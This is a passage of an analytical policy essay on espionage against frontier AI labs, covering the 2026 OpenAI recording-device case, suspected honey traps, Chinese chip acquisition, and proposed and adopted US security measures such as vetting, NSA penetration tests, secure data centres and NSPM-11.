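Harris and Harris had warned that a spy might listen in on a lab, but they described no case of it. In autumn 2026 OpenAI found a recording device in a conference room that its executives used. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into a USB port on the back of a television. Its contents were encrypted. According to Justice Department dates reported in Hindustan Times' *Who is Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI employee caught planting a recording device*, the device was installed on or about 28 September and OpenAI found it two days later.

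OpenAI said it used its own models to work out what the device was and where it came from, and identified one of its engineers. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen, on 9 October (one account gives the date as 8 October). He had joined OpenAI's product team in July 2025, after studying at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and working at Meta for several years.

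The device reveals little about who was behind it. According to The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026), investigators identified it as a thumb-sized development board with a camera sensor, a microphone and a memory card. A Chinese company makes the board, but anyone can buy one, so its origin is no evidence of Chinese involvement. A man acting alone could have used it, but so could an intelligence service that deliberately chose a cheap component.

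In the complaint against Alfozan, prosecutors also say that he used an office tool to look up meeting rooms, calendars and the whereabouts of executives. In September, someone using a chatbot account linked to his wife had asked how to install a recording device and access it remotely. Cameras filmed him near and inside the room several times before the device was discovered, and OpenAI found a second recorder in a bag he had left at work. These details come from Mediafax's *Anchetă FBI după o descoperire suspectă în sediul OpenAI*, which draws on Politico. OpenAI said at the time that it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data.

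That is good news about the weights, but executives could have revealed other valuable secrets in this room, where they met to discuss unpublished research, product plans and business deals. If researchers are right that an expert can explain some training methods in ten minutes, recording a conversation could be a better way to steal those methods than hacking a server, though the spy would need some luck to record the right meeting.

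Alfozan is charged with intercepting oral communications, for which the maximum sentence is five years. He has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors didn't charge him with espionage, theft of trade secrets or acting for a foreign government. But the FBI's director, Kash Patel, said Alfozan had been trying to capture conversations about OpenAI's "super intelligence technology", and the local federal prosecutor called the case a matter of national security.

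The evidence for a Saudi connection came up in the argument over bail. Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reported that Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan held as a flight risk in October, after prosecutors cited his frequent contact with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family. Prosecutors also said that a member of the Saudi military had booked and paid for a flight for Alfozan's wife and son several days after the arrest. These contacts would help someone who wanted to leave the country. They would also be consistent with spying for Saudi Arabia, but a well-connected citizen in trouble abroad could have them for other reasons, and help for his family after the arrest doesn't show who, if anyone, gave him instructions before it.

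In November the prosecutors told the court that they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had spied, stolen trade secrets or worked for another government. A week later, on 24 November, Judge Tse agreed to release him on a $1 million bond. According to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*, the judge said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now."

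At the same hearing, prosecutor Nick Parker said that one of Alfozan's devices held 540 recordings, including dozens of OpenAI meetings. He also said investigators had "certainly" found trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer. This doesn't quite contradict what his office had said the week before, since an engineer may have confidential material on a computer without having stolen it, and investigators were presumably still reviewing what they had seized. Alfozan's lawyer, David Rizk, expects most or all of the government's concerns to "prove illusory".

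If Parker is right that dozens of meetings were recorded, that is worse for OpenAI than the recorder in the conference room, which the company found quickly, within about two days. Dozens of meetings is a lot to record in one room in two days, so at least some of the recording probably happened at other times or places without anyone noticing.

On 25 November, after the judge's decision on bail, the Justice Department asked the court to return Alfozan to custody, arguing that his ties to Saudi Arabia, including extensive communications with officials there, gave him a reason to abandon the United States. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported that a judge would hear the request on 3 December. The trial was due to begin on 20 January 2027, although the defence planned to ask for a delay.

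### Strangers at the gym

A New York Times investigation covered the Alfozan case alongside other suspected spying on technology companies. It was based on court documents and more than twenty interviews with former law-enforcement officials, technology employees and security experts. The Italian news site Key4biz summarises the findings in *Le trappole sessuali nella Silicon Valley sono un problema anche per Google*.

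Early in 2026 a woman approached an engineer from Google's AI division at a New York gym. She said she came from a town near his hometown in California and that she loved climbing, as he did. He turned down her invitation to dinner, and the next day he ran into her again near his hotel. He reported both encounters to Google's security team, which later told him she was very probably a spy.

The story is more specific than most of what Gladstone's sources described, and the man at the centre of it was a witness himself. But the summary doesn't say how the security team reached its conclusion or which country it suspected. The investigation covered spying by China, Russia, Gulf states and rival companies, and any of them might have wanted to meet a Google engineer. The approach also failed, so it illustrates only an attempt on a lab.

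A member of the same security team said that suspected "honey traps", attempts to get information from someone by winning their trust or seducing them, had nearly doubled over the past year. Many of the targets worked in the AI division. Without the number of cases, we can't tell whether they rose from five to ten or from fifty to a hundred. Some of the rise may also reflect more reporting, since staff who have been warned about spies are more likely to report a friendly stranger. Some companies discussed whether to stop sending single men to international conferences. That would be unfair to single men and would not cover married men, who may be easier to blackmail.

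In another October arrest, American authorities accused a man of following and threatening an employee of the software company Palantir, on the Russian government's instructions, because of the company's support for Ukraine. If the accusation is true, a foreign government had a technology worker threatened inside the United States. That makes Gladstone's account of pressure on lab staff more believable, even though the country, company and purpose were different.

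Jensen Huang lost his job as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 after admitting to an affair with Alice Huang, a business associate whom US officials suspect of working with Chinese intelligence. Nvidia's board said it had no reason to believe that the affair had compromised national security, according to Mint's *Behind the Nvidia affair sits a vast Chinese spying machine*. China dismissed the spying allegation as pure invention.

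The affair prompted The New York Times to publish what it had learned about China's Ministry of State Security and chips. Western and Asian officials said anonymously that the ministry had spent at least two years helping Chinese companies obtain restricted AI chips, including by smuggling. Antena 3's *Cum face China rost de cipurile AI interzise de SUA* relays their claim that a special team runs the campaign and reports directly to the minister, Chen Yixin. The team also collects intelligence on the chip industry and its suppliers.

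If the officials are right, chips have been a priority for the service that Gladstone fears most, which makes sense given China's shortage of computing power. But the ministry can pursue other targets at the same time. One European intelligence agency estimates that around 600,000 people in China work on intelligence and security, far more than in any Western country, so a few dozen of them could be working on OpenAI without noticeably reducing the effort on chips.

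CrowdStrike's report, which covers the year to the end of March 2026, also describes AI developers as high-value targets for hackers linked to governments. Mediafax's account of the report names no frontier lab that these hackers got into. The report describes North Koreans using false identities to get remote jobs at technology companies. Most of their pay goes to the regime, and their access also lets them gather information. This is a rare public example of a state placing many of its own people inside American companies, which it did through ordinary job applications.

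### Why stolen weights are missing from these cases

None of the cases in the table involves a foreign government taking a frontier lab's weights. Meta's LLaMA weights got out in 2023 through a public leak. Claims that a state has stolen weights, such as the one by Gladstone's anonymous insiders, lack public evidence comparable to the evidence against Ding.

That is limited comfort, because a theft of this kind is unlikely to become public. The cases that do come out are not representative. Ding and Alfozan both lived in California, where the FBI could arrest them and search their computers, but a hacker working from Beijing is in no such danger. Distillation necessarily leaves a record of every question and answer on the victim's own servers. Someone who copies weights tries to leave no record, and if the lab finds one anyway, it may not want its customers and investors to know. So the public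 would hear mostly about employees and fraudulent accounts even if foreign hackers were doing more damage than either.

The number of publicly known cases also depends on how hard the government looks. According to Key4biz's summary, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which oversees security at companies doing classified work, recorded about 2,900 attempts by foreigners to get sensitive information or technology from cleared companies and universities in the 2025 fiscal year, around 7% more than the year before. The total includes attempts of every kind across many industries, reported by organisations whose clearances require them to watch for them. A lab that does no classified work has no equivalent duty, so attempts to break into it may not appear in any statistics.

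The Trump administration has dismantled the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, which the Justice and Commerce Departments set up under President Biden. The strike force coordinated the expanded case against Ding and had brought criminal charges in 25 cases by the end of 2024. The White House rejects the criticism and says that counterintelligence arrests rose by 42% in 2025. Even so, officials could be arresting more people overall while bringing fewer of the slow, technical cases that a theft from an AI lab requires.

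## What the remedies would cost and which have been adopted

If a lab is exposed to espionage, cheap measures such as warning it about foreign hackers' methods are justified even if no spy works there. More disruptive measures, such as a national superintelligence project, need a stronger case because they could drive away researchers or provoke China.

*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay by Sella Nevo for the Institute for Progress, contains one of the most detailed lists of proposals. Nevo, a co-author of RAND's 2024 study, wants Washington to spend two to three years preparing SL5 defences. He argues, as the 2024 study does, that competition discourages companies from doing this alone. He adds that they bear only part of the harm. For example, if a foreign power plants a hidden flaw in a model to exploit in wartime, the developer's peacetime profits don't suffer. When he wrote,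 Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI had made no concrete security commitments for comparable models.

### Warnings from the intelligence agencies

The least intrusive proposal is for the government to tell labs what it knows about the threats to them. Harris and Harris want regular updates and a quick way to declassify information that labs could use. Nevo would add emergency reports and faster security clearances, so that key staff could read the classified version. He also wants clear procedures for staff to report threats and suspicious approaches to the government.

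Warning the labs would take little more than analysts' time. But a warning can reveal how an agency learned of an operation, and if China really has agents in every lab, some warnings would reach Beijing. Chinese intelligence could then change its methods. The agencies could reduce that risk by briefing only a few people with security clearances, or by publishing a version of the warning that hides the source.

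*Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* (Johnson, 2026) covers one published warning, the joint advisory on distillation. The labs probably knew much of what the advisory contained. A warning about a bribed engineer or a tampered chip would be more useful to them but harder to publish.

### Letting the NSA attack the labs

Harris and Harris want the National Security Agency (NSA) to work directly with every frontier lab and test its defences by trying to break in. Nevo proposes quarterly tests led by the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA. The testers would use secret software flaws, physical intrusion and deception, and would sometimes start with an employee's login. Labs would have to fix critical weaknesses quickly.

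Unlike Gladstone's interviews, tests like these could prove that a lab was exposed, for example if a team copied dummy weights unnoticed. The testers might also find traces of an intruder.

Labs have reason to hesitate before letting a spy agency map their networks, since the agency could learn their secrets or keep a way back in. Relations with the government can also turn hostile. According to MeriTalk's *White House Orders AI Push Across National Security Agencies*, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told agencies to cut ties with the company, and the defence secretary labelled it a "supply chain risk". Anthropic filed two lawsuits alleging illegal retaliation.

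The NSA would also take a risk, because a software flaw it reveals in a test may be useless abroad once the maker fixes it. Private testers could therefore do the routine work, and the NSA could try only the techniques they can't imitate. A written agreement could limit what the NSA keeps. The labs would still have to trust the NSA, but they would know what they were agreeing to.

### Vetting and the researchers it could drive away

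Harris and Harris say serious vetting would involve detailed inquiries into where a researcher's family lives and where he has travelled, continuous monitoring of his communications, and reviews of his personal phone and laptop. They acknowledge that some of this would violate privacy, slow research and frustrate researchers, but justify it by the pressure China can put on employees' relatives.

The best-known figures on researchers' origins come from MacroPolo, a think tank of the Paulson Institute. Its *Global AI Talent Tracker* uses people with papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, as its sample of top researchers. In the 2022 sample, 38% of those working at American institutions had earned their first degree in China, up from 27% in 2019, and 37% had earned theirs in the United States.

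The 38% figure includes people at universities and classifies researchers by where they first studied, so some will since have become American citizens. It therefore doesn't measure the share of lab employees who are Chinese nationals, and it is four years old. Still, it makes the 2025 report's claim about "a large fraction" of frontier researchers believable, and it suggests how much talent the country could lose.

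Most people who fail even an accurate vetting check would be innocent, because spies are rare. Suppose five of a lab's 1,000 employees work for a foreign service. If a check catches four of them and wrongly fails 5% of everyone else, about 50 of the 54 people who fail are innocent, and one spy remains at the lab. If some of those 50 then move to China, they take their knowledge with them, including any method they can explain in ten minutes, so vetting that is too harsh could cause the losses it is meant to prevent.

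The Justice Department's China Initiative is the nearest precedent for how the remedies could affect researchers. It began in November 2018 to combat economic espionage and trade-secret theft, but many of its cases against academics alleged undisclosed ties to China, not theft. In December 2021 MIT Technology Review found that nearly 90% of the defendants it could identify were of Chinese heritage, and that about a quarter of all defendants had been convicted. Some of the others were still awaiting trial or were in China, beyond the reach of American courts. But some cases had collapsed, and in January 2022 prosecutors dropped their charges against Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT.

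The department ended the initiative the following month. Matthew Olsen, who ran its national security division, said the initiative had helped create a harmful perception that prosecutors applied a lower standard to people with ties to China. He also said he had seen no sign that bias had driven any decision.

The initiative may have led some scientists to leave the United States. For *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), Xie, Lin, Li and colleagues surveyed 1,304 professors of Chinese origin at American universities and found widespread fear, which led many to consider leaving the country or to avoid applying for federal grants. Publication records also showed a steady rise in the number of scientists of Chinese origin returning to China, though the pandemic and better jobs there may explain some of the rise.

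Vetting is milder than prosecution because people who fail a check lose a job, not their freedom. But they may never learn why they failed, and they get no trial at which to defend themselves. If vetting focused on the ethnic groups that Harris and Harris say China targets, some Americans would face more scrutiny because of their ancestry.

The 2025 report recommends clearing foreign researchers instead of excluding them. Harris and Harris call Chinese researchers "invaluable to American tech for generations" and expect them to keep helping the US compete. They propose "aggressively expanding" Limited Access Authorizations, which allow foreign nationals to see specified classified information without a full clearance. National laboratories already use these to hire foreign talent. But officials grant them only in rare cases and not for Top Secret material, so the programme would need major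 changes to cover hundreds of AI researchers.

Harris and Harris also want faster and better background checks. Their sources said the process for Top Secret clearances was slow and failed to use some public information. One expert said a criminal record in one county might be missed after the person moved. Harris and Harris would let labs hire and dismiss staff based on improved checks, and think an executive order could probably allow this.

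That looks optimistic, because an executive order can't override a statute, and federal law forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, except in jobs that legally require a clearance. Nevo thinks screening may need new legal frameworks and exceptions in employment law. He cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules as a precedent for screening private employees.

He would screen only people with access to sensitive systems, which seems more defensible. Access limits and monitoring of file transfers can cover everyone else, whatever their nationality. Linwei Ding joined Google about three years before he began uploading its files, so a check when he was hired might have found nothing, but an alert on his uploads could have stopped him. But technical controls can't stop someone from explaining a secret to a friend, so there is still a case for vetting the few people who know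 the most valuable methods.

### Secure sites

Former special operations and intelligence professionals told Harris and Harris that the simplest protection against eavesdropping is to build far from cities. Researchers might not want to leave San Francisco to live under close surveillance. Harris and Harris suspect that many of the best would go anyway because they see their work as a calling. That may be true, but they have no survey of researchers to support it. Anyone who refused to move could also join a competitor.

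The physical demands of SL5 also mean starting with new buildings. Nevo suggests three stages, to avoid spending everything on an untested design:

1. The government studies whether an SL5 data centre is feasible and whether any existing site could be adapted.
2. It builds small prototypes that run finished models but don't train new ones.
3. It builds full-scale sites with private partners, at a cost of "tens of billions" of dollars. The government owns them, and a partnership runs them much as the Energy Department's national laboratories are run today.

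If a developer discovered after training that its model was dangerous enough to need SL5, it could move the model to a prototype before the full-scale sites existed. Harris and Harris would start even smaller, with a single graphics processor or a group of eight that experts could attack, repair and attack again. They expect some prototypes to fail and want funders to tolerate failure as venture capitalists do.

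Some fixes don't require a new building. One of the special forces operators who visited a data centre said that simple add-ons would block the cheapest versions of an attack that could disable it for six months or more. It makes little sense to delay these until Congress has decided on a project costing tens of billions of dollars.

In response to the usual complaint that security slows research, Nevo argues that the government can create "optionality" by developing security tools now, which doesn't slow AI down, and deploying them only if they become necessary. This works well for buildings and chips, which take years to design. It works less well for protecting training methods, because undeployed tools don't protect what researchers discover this year. Staff will also have to learn to work with the tools once they become necessary, which is when a delay would hurt the lab most.

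Harris and Harris want private companies, perhaps with subsidies, to develop software that makes highly secure work more convenient. They think usable prototypes could be ready within 12 months. A published estimate of how much productivity a lab loses on an isolated network would help, and Anthropic's trial could provide one.

### A Manhattan Project for AI

The USCC argues for a national project mainly because it wants the US to be first. In November 2024 Jacob Helberg, one of its commissioners, told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. A project would also have security advantages, because the government could bring researchers together at a few guarded sites, with common rules and access to classified warnings. But it would concentrate the most valuable secrets in one programme.

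Harris and Harris neither endorse nor reject a national project. They list three arrangements: nationalising the labs, hiring them under contract, or influencing their work less directly, through funding or infrastructure. They concentrate on practical problems that they say America must solve "whether or not" it launches a project. But they also write at length about what a project would need, so a reader who already wanted one could use the report as a plan.

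Critics fear that a project would start or worsen an arms race. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that China would see the project as a bid for lasting dominance and have a strong reason to sabotage it. Harris and Harris's own findings strengthen this objection. If data centres are as cheap to disable as they say, announcing a project before securing its sites would give China a reason to attack early.

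Supporters reply that China is already racing. Harris and Harris point to a one-trillion-yuan investment in AI infrastructure that China announced within days of OpenAI's Stargate project. They say it "could be viewed" as a first move towards a national superintelligence strategy. News reports often gave the amount as $137 billion, but Harris and Harris prefer $275 billion, which adjusts for lower prices in China. The adjustment makes sense for land, labour and concrete, but it overstates how many foreign chips the money could buy. China could also use the data centres for ordinary services, and Kyle Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers weren't aiming for AGI.

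The argument depends heavily on China's aims, which are disputed. An American project to build superintelligence before China would provoke it less than critics fear if China is already trying to build it as fast as it can. Otherwise, the project could prompt China to start doing so.

In November 2025 Trump announced the Genesis Mission, which he compared to the Manhattan Project in "urgency and ambition" (The White House, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, 2025), but it was not the programme the USCC had asked for. According to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), the mission combines the national laboratories, supercomputers and scientific data in one research system. It aims to speed up science with AI and doesn't put the frontier labs under government control.

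### Attacking rival projects

The most aggressive proposal comes from Harris and Harris, who say in the executive summary of the 2025 report that a national project should be part of an offensive counterintelligence effort that "disrupts similar projects by adversaries". They would also quickly use new AI abilities offensively if these could give America more time.

In a race, delaying a competitor can be as useful as moving faster. But sabotage invites retaliation, and the report itself describes American data centres as easy to damage and dependent on Chinese parts. China might also treat an attack on its data centres as the start of a wider conflict. Several of the report's sources predicted that China would probably sabotage American labs anyway, which is a good reason to prepare a response but does little to justify striking first.

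Elsewhere, the report makes a more modest case for deterrence. It says that perfect security is impossible and calls for defences good enough for investigators to identify an attacker, so that the United States can credibly threaten to retaliate. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang go further, arguing that if each side could sabotage the other's project, neither would dare to seek superintelligence alone. Both arguments depend on the threat of an attack, whereas the report's executive summary calls for actual disruption.

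### What the government has done

In October 2024, President Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI. It made foreign operations against the American AI sector a high intelligence priority and told agencies to give developers timely security warnings. *National Security Memorandum on AI*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, classifies the memorandum as applying mainly to the government, not to companies. Harris and Harris wrote in their April 2025 report that the labs weren't getting regular threat intelligence. If they were right, the memorandum had changed little by then.

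The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also called for agencies to work with leading developers against hackers and insider threats, for a centre to share information on AI security, and for technical standards for highly secure data centres. The plan set out instructions and aims for the government but created no duties for labs.

Congress went a little further in its annual defence acts. The act for fiscal year 2025 gave the NSA's AI Security Center a basis in law. The 2026 act required the Pentagon to draw up cyber and physical security standards for the AI it buys, covering theft and insider threats, and to apply them through contracts. These standards could bind a frontier lab, but only if it sells to the Pentagon.

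The broadest measure is The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June to replace Biden's memorandum. According to DiMolfetta's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026), it directs agencies to guard frontier models and data centres. NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the NSA 120 days, until 3 October, to develop partnerships with companies. These partnerships "may" include sharing threat intelligence, joint testing, help with vetting, security research and better protection for data centres.

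That list covers much of what Nevo and Gladstone had proposed, but the partnerships are for "willing" companies. The "joint AI red-team exercises" on offer could mean trying to break into a lab, or only testing how its models behave. Agencies must also plan highly secure computing facilities, but for national security work and only if Congress provides the money.

The memorandum does put pressure on companies in one way, by requiring agencies to end contracts, where the law permits, with firms that repeatedly act against its policies. Those policies include keeping AI reliable, secure and available to the military. Officials can grant exceptions of up to a year for reasons that include sharing threat intelligence, so the government could keep warning a company about spies even while ending most of its other business with it.

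An executive order from the same week, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is also voluntary. It asks companies to submit advanced models for government testing before release, according to MeriTalk. It also provides for industry and government to find and fix software flaws together, which could help labs indirectly through the open-source libraries they use.

### The accord and the new task forces

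On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls on their models, a team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work, according to the commitments quoted in RedState's *Trump Officially Inaugurates New Era of Super Intelligence* (2026).

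None of the four commitments mentions espionage or the theft of models. The first covers cyber security, but in terms of what models can do, including whether they might hack other systems. An auditor with access to a lab could also check who can copy its weights, but the accord doesn't require this. The vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

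Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, its task is to coordinate federal efforts to keep America ahead. Clayton's position could help the force get warnings to the labs. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Clayton may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards. Such a body could require members to meet a certain RAND level, but a company could presumably leave unless the law required membership.

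The Justice Department set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force in a memorandum of 13 October. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* says the task force will coordinate cases involving misuse of AI by foreign states, criminals and companies. Its members include the FBI and the department's National Security Division, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*.

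The new task force could take on theft cases, but its published purpose focuses on people who misuse AI, and someone can steal a model without otherwise misusing it. The task force is therefore not a clear replacement for the disbanded Disruptive Technology Strike Force, which pursued technology theft. IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026) cites The New York Times' judgement that the administration "showed little interest" in the threat from foreign spies.

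| Measure | Date | What it offers on lab security | Binding on labs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's national security memorandum | October 2024; replaced June 2026 | Threat warnings for developers | No |
| AI Action Plan | July 2025 | Cooperation, information sharing, data-centre standards | No |
| Defence act for 2026 | December 2025 | Security standards for AI the Pentagon buys | Only through contracts |
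| NSPM-11 | June 2026 | Warnings, testing, vetting, data-centre protection | No, though agencies may end contracts |
| White House accord | September 2026 | Outside audits of model controls | No |
| Super Intelligence Force | October 2026 | Coordination, possibly an industry standards body | No |
| Justice Department task force | October 2026 | Coordination of prosecutions | No |
| End of the Disruptive Technology Strike Force | Reported December 2026 | Removes a team that pursued technology theft | Not applicable |

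None of these federal measures requires every frontier lab to reach a particular security level. The closest general requirement comes from California, which since January 2026 has required large developers to publish, among other things, how they protect unreleased model weights. Each company decides how strict its published rules are, and the state can fine it for breaking them.

None of the measures can be clearly traced to Gladstone or the USCC either. The White House cites no outside report in NSPM-11, and its explicit mention of distillation reflects a complaint the labs had made. Its offers of warnings, vetting and joint testing resemble the 2025 report's recommendations, but they also resemble Nevo's, and his essay links to that report. Gladstone may have influenced officials through private briefings, which would leave no public trace. The government has not adopted the 2024 assessment's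 most distinctive proposals, a federal licensing agency and legal limits on training powerful models.
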